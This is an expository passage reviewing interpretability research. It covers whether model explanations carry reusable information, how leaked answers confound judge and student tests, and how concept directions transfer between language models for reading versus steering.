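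Even this small advantage might not come from a description of how the model computes. Only exact matches counted, so the judge could have benefited from learning how a model phrases its answers or how readily it answers "NA". A sharper test would use only questions that two models answer differently. Information about the task can't predict both answers, so a text that still helped predict its own writer's answers more than the other model's would have to contain something about that writer.

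### When the text gives away the answer

The judge may also have found the answer in the explanation. The prompts that Hong and Roth print contain the two questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. A judge without the passage has to guess many of the answers, and any explanation that quotes or summarises the passage gives the judge facts it needs.

In one example, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted 1890. According to the model's reasoning, the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, but not an Office of Eastern Medicine. Given this reasoning, the judge correctly predicted "NA". It needed no insight into the model, because the reasoning had already established that the passage contains no answer.

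The same worry could explain why whole sentences helped and single words didn't. For Llama, the most influential sentence in the passage added 16.9 points and a random one added 4.5, so the selection matters. But the sentence behind the first answer is also more likely to help with a second question on a similar point. The rewritten attributions are harder to explain this way, because they often repeated the same facts but added only about 2 points.

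Pal and colleagues tried to prevent copying by deleting stated answers. This made the biggest difference for the weakest model, Nemotron, which solved 39 problems with GPT-OSS's full reasoning but only 26 after the deletions, so it had probably copied some answers. For the other receivers, deleting the answers from GPT-OSS's, QwQ's or DAPO's text changed the score by at most six problems.

Deleting the answer from an explanation doesn't always conceal it, especially in a calculation. Suppose a patient weighs 81 kg and is 1.8 m tall, and the question asks for the body-mass index. The reasoning might square the height to get 3.24 and end with an instruction to divide 81 by that number. The answer, 25, never appears, but the receiver only has to do one division to get it. In a sense the receiver has reused the explanation, but it may not have learned anything it could apply to the next patient.

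### Training a student

A test with a student model avoids this problem by withholding the explanation during the test. Hong and Roth trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate each of the larger models, which served as teachers. Two versions of the student had to produce both an answer and an explanation, but training corrected one version only on the answer and the other on both. At test time, both versions received only a passage and a new question. The score is how much more often the version trained on explanations matched the teacher's answer than the other version did.

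Training on reasoning text added 15.3 percentage points with Llama as the teacher but only 3.3 with Mistral. Explanations written after the answer added 0.5 points with Llama and 4.3 with Mistral, slightly more than Mistral's reasoning did. The most influential sentence had helped the judge considerably but made almost no difference to the student (between −1.0 and 0.2 points across the three teachers). This supports the suspicion that the judge had mostly used the sentence for its facts.

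The result for Llama is good evidence of reuse, because the student applied what it had learned to new questions. Hong and Roth reasonably argue that leaked answers are a less likely explanation here than in the judge test. But the student may have become better at reading passages in general, which would make it agree more often with any competent teacher. To test this, a researcher could train two students on Llama's answers, one with Llama's reasoning and the other with Mistral's. If both students imitated Llama equally well, the benefit would have come from information about the task.

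### Moving a concept direction to another network

Reasoning text can go straight into another model's input, but a concept direction can't. Two networks may have different numbers of activations, and even if the numbers match, the first activation in one has no particular connection to the first in the other. A researcher therefore has to fit a map between the two spaces. The usual method is to run both networks on the same texts, record the activations at one layer of each, and find the matrix $M$ and constants $b$ that make this as accurate as possible:

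$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two networks' activations for the same text. Fitting the map requires no concept labels, so someone who has found a direction for "French" in network A can look for its counterpart in network B without collecting examples of French again.

The counterpart depends on the purpose. Suppose that each network has two activations, and that the map from B back to A works like this:

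- A's first activation = 2 × B's first − B's second
- A's second activation = B's second

If A's first activation measures "French", a researcher reads "French" in B by computing 2 × B's first activation − B's second, which is the direction (2, −1). To make B write French, the researcher needs the change in B that corresponds to raising A's first activation by 1 and leaving A's second unchanged. That change is (0.5, 0), a different direction.

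*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested both uses with a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then transferred directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between the models. They measured reading by how often a direction ranks a text with the concept above one without it, where guessing would score 50%. If a model's own direction scores 97% and a transferred one scores 90%, the transferred direction keeps 40/47, or 85%, of the performance above chance.

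In the experiment, transferred directions kept 81–91% of this reading performance and 44–93% of the steering effect that the receiving model's own direction achieved. In 11 of 12 cases, they kept a smaller share of the steering effect than of the reading performance. Sadeghi and Becker describe this as a tendency because nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral texts, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

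Their results within a single model support the earlier distinction between a concept that a researcher can read and one that the network uses. The direction that was best for reading truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. The researchers adjusted the strength of both directions so that they disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

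Transfer between models of the same family is also incomplete. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps to and from each model together, with a penalty if translating activations there and back changed them. Directions for reading concepts, taken from a model less than half the size, worked about as well in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model as its own did. Directions for changing the language of a Gemma model's replies transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. A transferred sparse autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the receiving model, but starting from it reduced the computation needed for training by 30–50%.

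Other results fit this pattern. In one example from *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025), a direction for dogs from a small Gemma model made a larger one continue an unrelated sentence with a remark about a dog-catcher. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that, in most cases, directions from two small Llama models steered a larger one much as its own directions did. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), which transfers a collection of labelled concepts to new models, found that directions computed in the receiving model still steered it better than transferred ones.

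A good map between activations doesn't guarantee that two networks have matching concepts. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, trained sparse autoencoders for several image models and computed two scores. The translation score reflects how well one model's features can rebuild another model's activations, while the consistency score reflects whether each feature stands for the same concept in both models. A perfect score on either would be about 1.

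| Training objective | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Matching features | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Training for good translation did little to make the features match, so a feature's name in one model may be wrong for its counterpart in another. The features matched well only when training rewarded matching. Such training is useful for applying one set of labels to several models, but the resulting match doesn't show that the models had the same concepts beforehand.

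A direction can transfer perfectly between two networks even if neither uses the concept. If two bird classifiers both track belly colour but classify birds by the branch they sit on, a "yellow belly" direction from the first could read belly colour accurately in the second. The label would be correct in both networks, even though belly colour plays no part in their decisions.
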